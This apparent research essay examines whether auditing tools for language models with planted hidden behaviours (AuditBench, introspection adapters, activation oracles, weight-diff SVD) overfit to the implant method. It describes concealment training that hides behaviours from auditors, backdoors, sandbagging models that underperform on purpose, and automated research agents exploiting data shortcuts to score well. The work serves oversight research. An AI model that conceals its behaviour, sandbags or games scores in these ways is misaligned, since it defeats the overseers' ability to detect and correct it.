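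The invented replies were an implant signature. They had nothing to do with flattery or political loyalty, and models given the same behaviours without the faulty data did not produce them. They showed only that a model had been altered, so an agent could not have used them to identify the hidden behaviour, but a tool that looked for odd output could have used them to pick out half of the benchmark's models. The team found them in a quality check after training the models, and other published model organisms may contain similar faults that nobody has looked for.

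### What differs between the configurations

AuditBench shows that audit results depend heavily on the training configuration, but it is weaker evidence that the implant method itself makes the difference, because the strength of the behaviour also varied. For each model, the researchers ran 50 scenarios designed to bring out the behaviour and had a language model score the answers. All the trained models showed their planted behaviour more than the Llama model without this training did, but the researchers did not adjust the training so that the document-trained and transcript-trained versions showed it equally often. If one version flatters in nearly every answer and another in half of them, the first will be easier to audit regardless of any other effects of its training.

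The two planting methods also differ in several ways. There were far more documents than transcripts, and only the transcripts included everyday conversations. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote the documents. The 51.3 and 22.2 per cent results also involve different concealment methods, so the gap between them cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

### Tools that rely on the shape of the fine-tuning

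Some newer tools use AuditBench models in a way that shows how a tool can depend on the recipe. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduces two of them, both of which need a reference model. Adversarial decoding exaggerates the differences between the word predictions of the fine-tuned model and those of the reference, so that words too improbable to appear in normal sampling come to the surface. The other tool, SVD rank truncation, works on the weights. For each weight matrix, the auditor subtracts the parent's values from the fine-tuned model's to obtain the change ΔW. A singular value decomposition (SVD) then writes this change as a sum of simple parts, in order of size:

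ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Each u and v is a direction, and σ gives the size of the change along it. The auditor keeps only the largest part and adds it back to the parent:

W′ = W_parent + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

The post *svd on weight differences for model auditing* reports that, on AuditBench models, applying SVD to the weight changes from fine-tuning can keep the planted behaviour while discarding the concealment training. The auditor would then have a model that still misbehaves but no longer hides it.

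This result may depend partly on how the AuditBench models were trained. Their developers trained the behaviour and the concealment as separate adapters, so the change in each matrix is the sum of the two adapters' changes. If the behaviour adapter made the larger change, the largest part of the decomposition would come mostly from it. There is much less reason to expect this separation in a model that learned the behaviour and the concealment in the same training run. In an organism made by integrated training, the planted examples are a few per cent of the data, so the largest part of ΔW would more likely reflect what the other examples taught.

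Ranking completions by perplexity gap is another technique whose success should depend on the recipe. Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a text, averaged over its tokens. The auditor collects many completions x from the fine-tuned model and computes

gap(x) = log PPL_reference(x) − log PPL_tuned(x)

where PPL is the perplexity. A large gap means that the fine-tuned model finds the text far more natural than the reference does, so the auditor reads the completions with the largest gaps first. A sentence about PRISM-4 and its habit of flattery would rank very high, because the reference has never met PRISM-4. The ranking should therefore work well on organisms that leak their training documents. It can't recover a leak that never occurs, and where a behaviour consists of a slight preference expressed in ordinary words, the gap may be no larger than for many harmless changes of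 style.

### Making the behaviour equally strong

Szablewski and colleagues designed their experiment to remove the main weakness of the AuditBench comparison. They implanted three behaviours: the false beliefs about cake baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven methods for each behaviour. One was integrated DPO, and the other six were post-hoc DPO, transcripts and synthetic documents, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The current version covers 61 such models, up from 54 in the first version, and 96 students distilled either from them or from models that were only instructed to show the behaviour.

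To match behaviour strength, the researchers varied the learning rate and the amount of training data until the organisms in each family showed their behaviour about equally often. They then checked this on 435 new prompts about the relevant subject, with a language model judging the answers. Nearly all the organisms showed the behaviour at a rate within six percentage points of the integrated version's. The OLMo organisms that had learned about cakes from documents were slightly more than six points below it.

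Two more checks tested what an auditor could learn without any special tool. On 1,000 prompts about other subjects, no organism in the main comparison showed its behaviour more than 1 per cent of the time. The researchers also gave samples of ordinary answers to a language model that had not been told the behaviour and asked it to guess. This revealed almost nothing, except for the OLMo organisms trained on documents about submarines. The researchers left these out of the main results, along with their Gemma counterparts and students, because their behaviour was visible without looking inside the model.

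They then applied four white-box tools, mostly to the difference between each organism's activations and those of an earlier checkpoint:

- **Activation oracles** described the differences on 20 unrelated prompts. An investigator that did not know the behaviour read the descriptions and named what it thought fine-tuning had introduced. The score is the share of verdicts that judged this correct.
- **Steering** added the average difference to the activations while the model answered unrelated requests. Another uninformed investigator compared steered with normal answers, and a judge rated its guess from 1 to 5.
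- **The logit lens** and **the Jacobian lens** turned the average difference into words. A judge that did know the behaviour marked the relevant ones among the top 100, and the score is their total probability.

The lens scores therefore measure how visible the subject is to someone who already knows what to look for, while the oracle and steering scores come closer to a real audit. The first version of the work used sparse autoencoders instead of the Jacobian lens. The researchers moved the autoencoders to an appendix because only one of twelve Gemma organisms scored above the level they attributed to noise, and only slightly.

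### Different winners for different behaviours

The table shows the strength of each behaviour in the OLMo organisms and the highest probability that the logit lens assigned to relevant words at any of three layers. "Mixed" means that half of the training examples were unrelated to the behaviour. All figures are percentages.

| Implant method | Submarines: strength | Submarines: logit lens | Italian food: strength | Italian food: logit lens | Cakes: strength | Cakes: logit lens |
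|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5 | 3.4 | 11.5 | 2.4 | 30.6 | 0.20 |
| DPO, mixed | 77.5 | 9.5 | 12.9 | 1.9 | 29.7 | 0.03 |
| DPO, unmixed | 74.9 | 20.8 | 14.5 | 0.88 | 28.5 | 0.07 |
| Transcripts, mixed | 76.6 | 16.2 | 9.2 | 0.10 | 29.0 | 0.01 |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 75.2 | 68.7 | 11.3 | 0.09 | 30.6 | 0.04 |
| Documents, mixed | excluded | excluded | 14.0 | 0.12 | 24.4 | 2.1 |
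| Documents, unmixed | excluded | excluded | 11.5 | 0.04 | 23.4 | 2.4 |

The five submarine organisms mention submarines at similar rates, but their logit lens scores differ by a factor of about 20. The integrated organism has the lowest score even though it mentions submarines slightly more often than the others. Behaviour strength cannot explain this difference in scores, so the submarine results directly support the second premise.

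No implant method is consistently the easiest to audit. Unmixed transcripts score highest for submarines, documents for cakes and DPO for Italian food. Under the logit lens, the Italian food organisms don't follow the pattern AuditBench might suggest, that models trained on documents are easier to audit than models trained on transcripts. So a developer can't correct for the implant method with a fixed adjustment, such as subtracting a set number of points from every document-trained model's score.

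The small values need caution because many of the logit lens readings were below the noise threshold, which the researchers estimated by asking the judge for one behaviour to mark the words from organisms with a different behaviour. Integrated DPO's 2.4 per cent on Italian food looks high for a method that usually scores low, but it comes from the middle layer, where the researchers say no Italian food organism rose above the noise. The cake family's scores are hard to interpret throughout. They may differ little between most methods only because the tool finds almost nothing in any of them.

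The ranking can even change between neighbouring layers of the same models. At the last layer, the submarine organism trained on unmixed transcripts has the highest score, 68.7 per cent. One layer earlier, it has the lowest score of the five, 0.3 per cent, and the unmixed DPO organism has the highest, 10.1 per cent. A tool developer who used only the earlier layer would have concluded that training on transcripts makes the behaviour hard to read. How readable an implant method makes a model therefore depends on the tool and its settings.

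Integrated DPO gave more consistent results. Under both activation oracles and steering, the integrated organism had the lowest or second-lowest score, or very nearly so, for every behaviour in both OLMo and Gemma. The oracle-based investigator was correct about 10.8 per cent of the time on integrated organisms, compared with an average of 41.1 per cent across all trained organisms. If hidden behaviours in commercial models resemble those planted by integrated training, tests on the usual post-hoc organisms overstate how well these tools work.

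It is less clear which feature of integrated training accounts for the difference. The best comparison is with post-hoc DPO, which has the same objective. For the cakes, both used the same planting data, but the tools found least in this family. For Italian food, the integrated version rewrote answers from OLMo's original preference data, while the post-hoc version adapted other datasets, so both the data and the stage changed. The Gemma version was also less realistic because Google has not published Gemma's training data. The researchers instead gave the finished model an extra DPO stage with OLMo's data and planted the behaviour there.

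### Changing only part of the recipe

Szablewski and colleagues also varied some individual parts of the implant method, including how they made the preference pairs for the submarine organisms. In the original version, they took existing pairs about military subjects and had a language model rewrite the chosen answer to mention submarines. In the other, the same model invented the prompt and both answers. The organisms trained on invented data were generally harder to interpret, most clearly with the logit lens and steering, but the size of the gap varied and the methods no longer ranked in the same order.

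This gap sometimes appears even when the behaviour is no weaker. With unmixed post-hoc DPO, the organism trained on invented data mentioned submarines in 80.7 per cent of answers, against 74.9 per cent for the original, yet it was harder to read. However, to reach similar strength, the researchers had to change the number of examples and often the learning rate, as well as the data. They also have not identified which feature of the invented data made the difference. Still, a tool can score quite differently on two organisms that are both labelled "post-hoc DPO" and show the same habit about as often.

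Mixing in unrelated data had no reliable effect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it clearly lowered the score in two, clearly raised it in two and left it about the same in four. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' earlier finding that even a small amount of unrelated text weakens the traces. However, about 36 per cent of the dataset used for most of the mixing was duplicates, so the models probably saw some of the unrelated examples repeatedly. A benchmark developer can't assume that a mixed organism is a harder test than an unmixed one.

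Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's answers, had a much larger effect. The researchers matched each student's behaviour strength to its teacher's. Investigators using activation oracles were right about 16.3 per cent of the time on students of trained teachers, well under half their average on the trained organisms. The result depended on how the teacher had acquired the behaviour:

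| How the teacher learned the behaviour | Oracle accuracy on its students |
|---|---|
| DPO | 5.6% |
| Synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Transcripts | 28.9% |

All of these students learned from transcripts, with the same objective and at the same stage of training. They differed mainly in which model had written the transcripts. A test that treated "transcript distillation" as a single implant method would group organisms on which the same tool's accuracy differs about fivefold.

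The researchers suggest that post-hoc organisms are easy to read partly because their training data have an unnatural style. A student sees the behaviour only in answers that are otherwise normal for its teacher, so it would not pick up that style. But distilled students were still relatively easy to read when their teachers had received the behaviour as a written instruction, with no training. Some of these students also showed the behaviour where nothing called for it, or revealed it in ordinary answers, which makes them a poor comparison.

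Chance in the training process probably doesn't explain the differences between methods. The researchers trained the OLMo cake organisms three times with the data in different orders, and the scores mostly changed little. However, these scores were all close to zero and had little room to vary, so the submarine organisms would have provided a more convincing check. Changing the base model had a larger effect. The methods ranked similarly in OLMo and Gemma on the oracle and steering results for Italian food, but the rankings differed substantially for cakes.

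### What equal strength does not control for

Two organisms can show a behaviour equally often and still behave differently. An answer that mentions a submarine once counts the same as one that returns to submarines in every paragraph. The cake organisms could reach the same overall rate through different false facts, with one model consistently wrong about the oven temperature and another slightly wrong about everything. Such differences might affect an auditor's chances of success without being signatures of the implant method. Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge that small differences in behaviour remain and that richer measures would better separate the effect of the method from that of the behaviour.

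They also matched the organisms at only one level of strength per behaviour. The behaviours that appeared more often tended to be easier to read, but submarines may be an easier subject for the tools than Italian food. Researchers would have to train the same behaviour at several strengths with each method to measure the effect of strength itself. Without that, nobody can say how much of the AuditBench gap would remain if its organisms were equally strong.

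Both base models in the matched experiment are small, and none of the three behaviours involves deception or any attempt to avoid discovery. AuditBench partly addresses these limits, because its results come from a 70-billion-parameter model with more worrying behaviours and concealment training. However, its behaviours are not equally strong across implant methods. Both studies found that the implant method matters, which is good evidence for the premise, but the size of the effect in a large model with concealed, equally strong behaviours is unknown.

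Access to a reference model also affects how much scores vary between implant methods. When the researchers applied activation oracles to the Italian food organisms, scores were roughly the same for all methods without subtracting a reference model's activations, but differed greatly with the subtraction. A tool's scores can therefore be stable across methods because it detects something common to all of them, or because it detects little in any. Developers who want a tool that works regardless of the implant method would need to check that its scores are high as well as stable.

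A tool may score lower on integrated organisms because they are harder for every tool, for instance because the behaviour is more entangled with everything else the model learned. Or they may be harder only for tools whose developers tried them out on post-hoc organisms. Only the second explanation would mean that the tool has become fitted to one method. Szablewski and colleagues cannot distinguish the two, since they compared existing techniques across organisms and did not develop the same technique separately on each kind.

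## How auditing tools become fitted to one implant method

Several tools did badly on the integrated organisms that Szablewski and colleagues made, perhaps because developers had fitted those tools to other organisms. The third premise is that a tool developed on models from one implant method comes to depend on that method's signature.

A tool could become fitted to one implant method if its developers train it on model organisms made with that method, adjust its settings by hand until it does well on them, or have an AI agent adjust the settings. A tool can also become fitted to the individual models in its development set, or to the kinds of behaviour they show. Either would lower its score on new models, so a low score alone does not confirm that the tool is fitted to the implant method.

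### An early tool with limited transfer

Diff Interpretation Tuning, the forerunner of the introspection adapter, worked well on new models of the kind used to train it but failed almost completely on a different kind. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, each on a known subject. They then trained one LoRA adapter that makes any of these copies name its subject when asked.

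They did this separately for two kinds of model. In the first, 4,760 models had a hidden favourite subject, such as basketball, which they brought up only if the user's message began with a particular code number. In the second, 8,860 models had each learned to write news stories about one invented event, and the adapter had to make them produce the headline. The researchers kept back 100 models of each kind for testing, and a language model rated the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings for Qwen3-4B.

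| | Models with a hidden subject | Models trained on news stories |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on hidden subjects | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on news stories | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter worked well on its own kind of model and was almost useless on the other. Gemma 3 4B gave the same pattern.

The third premise predicts this, but more than the implant method changed. The adapters had to report a word or two in one case and a full sentence in the other. The researchers also always asked the question an adapter was trained on, so when a model had a hidden subject, they asked it for a news headline and had another model convert the answer.

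The adapter worked much better when Goel and colleagues changed only a detail of the fine-tuning. An adapter trained on models with rank-1 LoRA changes also worked on models with ranks up to 64. It still worked well on Gemma models in which fine-tuning had changed every weight, but noticeably less well on Qwen3-4B models fine-tuned the same way. The Qwen result is the only one here in which a change of method alone clearly lowered the score. Replacing the code number with an invisible character at a random place in the message made little difference, with a rating of 4.58.

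Goel and colleagues attributed the failure to transfer between the two kinds of model to a training set that was too small and too uniform. Introspection adapters were an attempt to correct this by using larger models and more varied model organisms.

### How introspection adapters learn

Suppose M is the parent model, Δᵢ is the change that fine-tuning made to create organism i, and A is the introspection adapter. Shenoy and colleagues train A to minimise

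L(A) = −E[ log p(y | x; M ⊕ Δᵢ ⊕ A) ]

where ⊕ means adding a change to the model's weights. The question x might be whether the model has any unusual characteristics, and y is a correct description of the organism's behaviour in the first person. E denotes the average over all the organisms and questions. Only A changes during this training, while M and every Δᵢ stay fixed.

Because the same A has to work for every organism, it cannot store one answer and must use Δᵢ to produce each one. But the loss does not constrain which aspect of Δᵢ A uses. If every Δᵢ comes from the same implant method, an adapter that can read behaviours only in the form this method gives them will have as low a loss as one that can read them in any form.

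After this first stage, the adapter often makes models report behaviours they do not have. Shenoy and colleagues therefore add a DPO stage, using the 10 per cent of behaviours they held out of the first. They collect the adapted models' descriptions of themselves, and a language model scores each for accuracy from 1 to 10. In each DPO pair, the chosen description scores at least 7 and the rejected one scores at least two points lower. Some pairs use the true description as the chosen answer, or a description of an unrelated behaviour as the rejected one. This stage helped on every category of organism they tested, and more on AuditBench than on most of the training categories, so more training on familiar organisms can improve transfer.

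The full training set has 682 organisms in eight categories.

| Category | Organisms | Example | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context | Demonstrations and 500 ordinary answers |
| Backdoors | 100 | Adds errors only when asked to fix spelling | Demonstrations with the trigger and 1,000 ordinary answers without it |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds invented times of day | 10,000 conversations, 6 to 15 per cent of them showing the quirk |
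| Obscured malign | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence | Harmful answers, often mixed with one or two harmless quirks |
| Heuristics | 98 | Always picks the cheapest home | Answers that follow a rule without stating it |
| Sandbagging | 28 | Answers mathematics correctly only with a password | Wrong answers from a small model and right ones from a better model |
| Harmful roleplay | 100 | Plays down fire risks | Conversations in a harmful role |
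| Benign roleplay | 100 | Acts as a careful medical expert | Conversations in a helpful role |

For most tests, Shenoy and colleagues trained their adapter on six of their eight categories, leaving out sandbagging and obscured malign organisms, because those six gave the best overall performance. For tests on sandbagging models, they used seven categories, including sandbagging, because this improved the results on those models. The choice of training set therefore depended partly on how well the adapter did on the models meant to test it.

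### Tests on other researchers' models

The adapter did transfer to models outside its training set. The table shows the main results, all on versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

| Test models | How researchers trained them | Result with the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| AuditBench, 56 models | Transcripts or synthetic documents, then concealment training | The investigator agent succeeded in 59% of audits |
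| Copy of the auditing-game model | Synthetic documents, demonstrations, then concealment training with DPO | The model named 16 of its 52 behaviours |
| Nine models that obey harmful requests in cipher | Harmless data that taught the cipher, then harmful requests and answers in cipher | One of five guesses was right in 57.8% of runs |
| Two sandbagging models from the UK AI Security Institute | A red team trained them to underperform on purpose | 33.0% of answers claimed some kind of sandbagging |

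The AuditBench result is the best evidence against a strong version of the third premise. None of the organisms used to train the adapter had learned from synthetic documents or been through concealment training, yet the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. It therefore succeeded at least once on at least 22 of the 28 document-trained models, even if all six failures were among them. The same holds for the 28 models with KTO concealment. One correct description in many attempts is a weak test, but a tool that relied entirely on the signature of training on demonstrations would not have passed it so often.

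The adapter's lead over other tools is less certain. Shenoy and colleagues compared the adapter's 59 per cent with 53 per cent for the next-best tool and 44 per cent for the best white-box tool. Sheshadri and colleagues give 58.0 per cent for scaffolded text completion in the revised AuditBench results, which come from corrected models. The adapter may no longer have much advantage, but the 59 and 58.0 per cent figures may come from different versions of the models.

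The copy of the auditing-game model reports only two of its behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it, but it never reports its underlying aim of scoring well with reward models. The adapter was trained mostly on organisms with one behaviour each, and on none whose behaviours served a shared aim. This failure probably has more to do with the kind of answer the adapter learned to produce than with the implant method.

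The adapter's training included nothing like the data planted in the cipher models. Each model first learned to read and write a cipher from 20,000 ordinary instructions, then trained on 317 harmful requests with encrypted answers. Of the 45 runs, 26 succeeded (57.8 per cent), including at least one for seven of the nine models. In a successful run, one of the guesses described the lack of refusals, but never the cipher.

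These guesses can be broad. One list that counted as correct included the guesses that the model complies uncritically with requests and that it refuses harmful ones. The list's first guess, that the model plays down medical emergencies, was a common false report. It would help to know how often the same procedure attributes uncritical compliance to models that do not have it.

The results on the sandbagging models come closest to showing a tool fitted to one implant method. Ten other detection techniques had failed to identify these models reliably. With the adapter, 33.0 per cent of their answers described the model as sandbagging, compared with 15.8 per cent for AuditBench models, which do not sandbag. But the descriptions followed the pattern of the models used to train the adapter. A typical answer incorrectly described the model as getting questions about current events wrong unless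 the user gave a password.

Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter may not be detecting sandbagging. The test models may share an unrelated feature with the sandbagging organisms in the training set, such as their training method or answer style, and the adapter could have learned to associate this feature with claims of sandbagging. It would then be responding to an implant signature and would miss a model that learned to sandbag in another way. The researchers had no harmless Llama models to rule this out with.

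### What the eight categories vary

A second experiment seems to measure the effect of varied training directly. Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters for Qwen3-14B on one, three, five or seven categories of organism, using seven different combinations for each number below seven. They then measured how often the adapted models described their behaviour correctly.

With more categories, this rate rose from 20.5 to 64.4 per cent on new behaviours from the training categories. On AuditBench it rose only from 1.9 per cent with one category to 10.0 per cent with five, and adding two more brought no improvement. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that more varied training data may not be enough to improve transfer beyond a certain point, at least in a model of this size.

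Shenoy and colleagues made every category of organism by using SFT to train a LoRA adapter on a finished model, with demonstrations of the behaviour as the data. No category uses synthetic documents, preference training, concealment training or integrated training.

The categories differ mainly in what the organism does and when. How the data were generated varies a little. Most demonstrations come from a model instructed to act out the behaviour, but the roleplay conversations come from earlier datasets, and the sandbagging data combine answers from a weak and a stronger model. The proportion of ordinary answers varies more. Organisms with rare quirks are the most likely to lack the content leaks that narrow training produces, because at least 85 per cent of their data do not show the quirk.

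The plateau therefore shows that adding more kinds of behaviour stops helping, at least for Qwen3-14B, but not whether adding more implant methods would help. If the adapter had become fitted to SFT on demonstrations, one would expect a plateau, because every new category would reinforce the same dependence. The experiment cannot confirm this, since AuditBench also has different behaviours and its models have learned not to reveal them.

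Training on more organisms of the same sort evidently does not improve transfer either. In a test with Llama 3.3 70B, Shenoy and colleagues trained the adapter on only 40 per cent of the behaviours in each category. It did slightly worse on new behaviours from those categories but no worse on AuditBench.

Model size is another possible explanation for the low AuditBench rates. In a separate comparison of Qwen models, accuracy on new behaviours from familiar categories rose from 37.7 per cent with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3 per cent with 14 billion. Shenoy and colleagues consider the larger parent model the most important of their changes to Diff Interpretation Tuning. A 14-billion-parameter model may be less able than a larger one to describe an unfamiliar behaviour, regardless of how researchers planted it.

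### Reports of behaviours that are not there

When Shenoy and colleagues attach an adapter to a model with no planted behaviour, the model tends to report behaviours from the adapter's training set. This happens most with the unmodified parent model. An auditor who did not know the training set might take such a report as evidence of a hidden problem.

These false reports show that the adapter is fitted to its training data, but not necessarily to the implant method. It has learned which descriptions are likely, and the model produces them when there is little else to report. This also affects tests on new implant methods, because a model whose behaviour is harder for the adapter to detect may produce more of these descriptions, and one may match the behaviour by chance.

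The mix of behaviours in the training set also affects what the adapter misses. Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters on seven of the eight behaviour categories, leaving out a different one each time. Descriptions of the more clearly misaligned AuditBench models were correct 25.6 per cent of the time when the training set included benign roleplay and 40.5 per cent when it did not. They suggest that training on a hundred organisms that were simply helpful made the adapter less likely to describe harmful behaviour.

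This comparison is less reliable than it looks because only one of the eight combinations leaves out benign roleplay, so the higher figure comes from a single adapter, and Shenoy and colleagues note that results vary considerably between training runs. If the effect is real, removing the benign organisms may not be the right remedy, since a tool trained only on harmful ones might raise more false alarms. The researchers suggest mixing harmful and harmless behaviours within each category, or using many more categories with fewer organisms in each.

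Another experiment tested whether the adapter depends on a behaviour being new. Shenoy and colleagues used two AuditBench behaviours, giving only praise to Anthropic researchers and hard-coding answers to pass coding tests. When they introduced these behaviours after training the adapter, the models described them correctly in 22 and 26 per cent of answers. The researchers then used the AuditBench models as parents, so every organism used to train the adapter had the behaviour, but none of the training descriptions mentioned it. The rates fell to 8 and 10 per cent.

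The behaviours and the transcripts that planted them were the same in both arrangements, so neither can explain the fall. The adapter seems to rely partly on a behaviour having been added recently to the model the adapter was trained for. Its training may also have taught it to ignore the behaviour, because thousands of correct answers never mentioned that behaviour. The rates were still well above those for the same models without an adapter, which were zero.

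### A latent ability or memorised models

Introspection adapters may have little opportunity to become fitted to one implant method because, according to Shenoy and colleagues, they mainly bring out an ability the model already has. In Qwen3-14B, adding the same vector at one layer raised the rate of correct reports to 2.38 times the rate without an adapter. A rank-1 adapter at a single layer achieved 68.9 per cent of the full adapter's performance. Changes this small can't store much about how hundreds of model organisms were trained.

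In a small, informal experiment, independent researchers matched the adapter's detection rate on some of its own organisms without using an adapter, by steering the model towards the role of a spy. They made the steering vector from unrelated role-playing prompts, without using the organisms, so the vector itself could not be fitted to them. But the researchers tried several roles, and they did not test the vector on AuditBench.

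However, the full adapter is large enough to memorise its training data. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) trained an adapter in the usual way, and its loss fell below 0.01 within 300 steps. By then, the adapter had largely memorised the descriptions paired with its training organisms. Its performance on AuditBench peaked early and fell slightly with further training.

Their remedy is to average the weights of two organisms:

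θ̃ = λθᵢ + (1 − λ)θⱼ

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the resulting model shows both behaviours to some degree. The adapter learns to make that model describe both. Because the researchers can produce a new mixture at every step, the adapter has much less chance to memorise particular models. When mixtures made up 75 per cent of the training examples, the average rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench across six adapters rose by 4.7 percentage points.

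The mixtures add no new implant method, because each combines two organisms from the existing set. Part of the adapter's weakness on AuditBench must therefore have come from memorising individual models, and developers can reduce that memorisation without making new organisms. The rest of the weakness may be due to the implant method, the behaviours or the concealment training.

Boëlle and colleagues also varied the training details while keeping the task the same, which comes closer to changing the method alone. They fine-tuned models on language tasks such as translation, and tested the adapter on new models trained for tasks covered in the adapter's training. For Gemma 3 1B, an adapter trained on rank-1 models scored almost the same on new rank-1 models (an average rating of 3.95 out of 5) as on rank-64 models (3.89). Changing the learning rate or the number of passes through the data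 did lower the ratings, though the mixtures reduced this loss. The adapter is therefore somewhat sensitive to how researchers trained a model, even when the task is familiar. All these changes are much smaller than the change from transcripts to synthetic documents.

### Tuning tools by hand

Tools that nobody trains on organisms still have settings that somebody has to choose. Sheshadri and colleagues chose theirs on the twelve development models, none of which had KTO concealment. Running the full investigator agent for every choice would have been too expensive. They instead used a language model that knew the hidden behaviour to judge whether a tool's outputs were strong evidence of it, and compared:

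- nine strengths for the steering vectors, settling on 0.75 for honesty steering and 1.25 for steering towards the answers that a revealing prefill produces
- eleven thresholds for how well a group of sparse autoencoder features must fit together before the agent sees it, settling on 0.4
- fifteen thresholds for how far the logit lens's predictions must differ from the model's final ones, settling on 12.

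They also rejected steering towards personas, such as a pirate or a paranoid character, because it worked less well on these models. With so few options, a developer can fit a tool to its development set only so far. Still, the results show the pattern one would expect from such fitting. The table compares the average success rate of the five white-box tools with that of the default agent, which could only chat with the model.

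| Planting method | Concealment | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | SFT | +6.7 points |
| Transcripts | SFT | Within 1 point |
| Synthetic documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

The white-box tools helped only with a type of model that was in the development set, and they made the agent worse on the KTO models, which were not in that set. But KTO models may simply be harder to read. Since KTO penalises confessions directly, it may also weaken the activations that would have led to them. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles all read the model's activations on 50 general questions intended to draw out hidden behaviour, and concealment training teaches the model not to reveal that behaviour when asked such questions. Tools tuned on KTO models might therefore have found just as little.

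KTO models were not much harder for the agent that could only chat. Going by the published averages, it succeeded in about 37 per cent of audits with SFT concealment and about 34 per cent with KTO. This general increase in difficulty is too small to explain why the white-box tools went from helping the agent on document-trained models to hindering it, but an increase that mainly affects these tools could still explain it.

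The development set also complicates the comparison, because AuditBench's final results include the twelve development models. All twelve are among the 28 with SFT concealment, so the SFT figures come partly from models that Sheshadri and colleagues used to tune the tools. Their main example of a useful white-box tool involves one of these, a document-trained model that is sceptical of AI regulation. Sparse autoencoders raised the agent's success on it from 1 of 16 runs to 8. Comparing only the eight behaviours not used for tuning would remove this advantage for the SFT models.

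Including a planting method in development also doesn't guarantee that a tool will work on it. Half of the development models had learned from transcripts, yet the white-box tools brought almost no benefit on transcript-trained models. Scaffolded text completion, by contrast, lost only four points on document-trained models when KTO replaced SFT. How well a tool suits a planting method seems to matter more here than whether its developers tuned it on that method.

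AuditBench cannot reveal every kind of fitting, because all its models play PRISM-4 and the system prompt in every audit tells them so. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned the sparse autoencoder and logit lens tools using that system prompt followed by a single question about the model's goal. A setting that works only for PRISM-4 would work equally well on SFT and KTO models, so comparing the two groups would not expose it.

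### Letting an AI agent optimise the tool

AI agents can try far more variants of an auditing tool than a person can, and could fit the tool to one implant method in the process. This risk is an inference from similar work, as there seems to be no published case from 2026 in which an agent optimised an auditing tool against model organisms.

The closest case is Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They had nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

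PGR = (P_method − P_weak) / (P_ceiling − P_weak)

P_weak is the weak model's accuracy, and P_ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when trained on the correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a best score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days and cost about $18,000.

The agents also found shortcuts. One task was to judge whether computer programs were correct, and Wen and colleagues had collected programs from several language models so that no single model's style would reveal the answer. The agents grouped the programs by the model that had written them, then used the share of correct programs in each group to judge the programs in it. An auditing tool that recognises how researchers made an organism, instead of what the organism does, would take the same kind of shortcut.

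Because of such shortcuts, Wen and colleagues had the agents optimise on a different task, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and used the programming and mathematics tasks only for testing. One of the agents' ideas worked on both test tasks, and another worked on mathematics but not on programming. When the researchers tried one of the best ideas on a production model at Anthropic, performance improved by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they hadn't adapted the idea well enough, but they also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models the agents worked with.

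*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) applies this sort of optimisation to alignment problems, which are closer to auditing. Its agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, trained models to avoid one problem at a time, such as deception or flattery. They changed the models' behaviour rather than the tools for finding it, but their results show that agents can already work on alignment problems that can be scored. AuditBench provides such a score for auditing tools, and its quick development tests would let an agent compare many variants of a tool.

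A simple model shows why the number of variants matters. Suppose that each variant of a tool has a development score

S = G + F + E

where G is its ability to find hidden behaviour regardless of the implant method, F is the help it gets from the method's signature, and E is luck. Choosing the variant with the highest S favours a high F and a high E as well as a high G. If all the variants were equally good at finding hidden behaviour and luck played no part, the choice would depend on F alone. With F normally distributed and a standard deviation of three percentage points, the best of 10 independent variants would have an F about 4.6 points above average, and the best of 1,000 about 9.7 points above.

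Limiting how often the agents can check their scores is unlikely to prevent this. Wen and colleagues found that limits suppressed the shortcuts only when extremely strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and still found the same shortcuts. Testing the winning variant on new organisms would remove the advantage that came from luck, but the tool would still benefit from F if those organisms were made with the same implant method.

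## Testing on an unseen distribution in machine learning

The fourth premise is that testing an auditing tool on models with behaviours planted by an unseen method exposes any reliance on the signature of a familiar method. The idea comes from other branches of machine learning, where researchers have tested image classifiers on unfamiliar kinds of picture and fraud detectors on unfamiliar kinds of attack. These tests have often exposed a hidden dependence, but some have missed one because the unseen data was too similar to the training data.

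### A new sample and a new distribution

The usual safeguard against luck is the holdout method, in which developers set aside some of their data for the final test. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, advises keeping this test set in a "vault" until the analysis is over. The test examples normally come from the same source as the training examples. If P is the distribution that produces both, the expected error of a predictor f is

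R_P(f) = E_(x,y)∼P [ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

Here x is an input, y is the correct answer, and ℓ measures how wrong f(x) is. The average error on the held-out sample estimates R_P(f), and the estimate becomes more precise as the sample grows.

A held-out distribution Q is a source of data that played no part in development. The expected error on it has the same form:

R_Q(f) = E_(x,y)∼Q [ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

In an audit, x is a model organism, y is its planted behaviour and f is the auditing tool. P covers organisms made with the implant methods the tool's developers used, and Q covers organisms made with another method.

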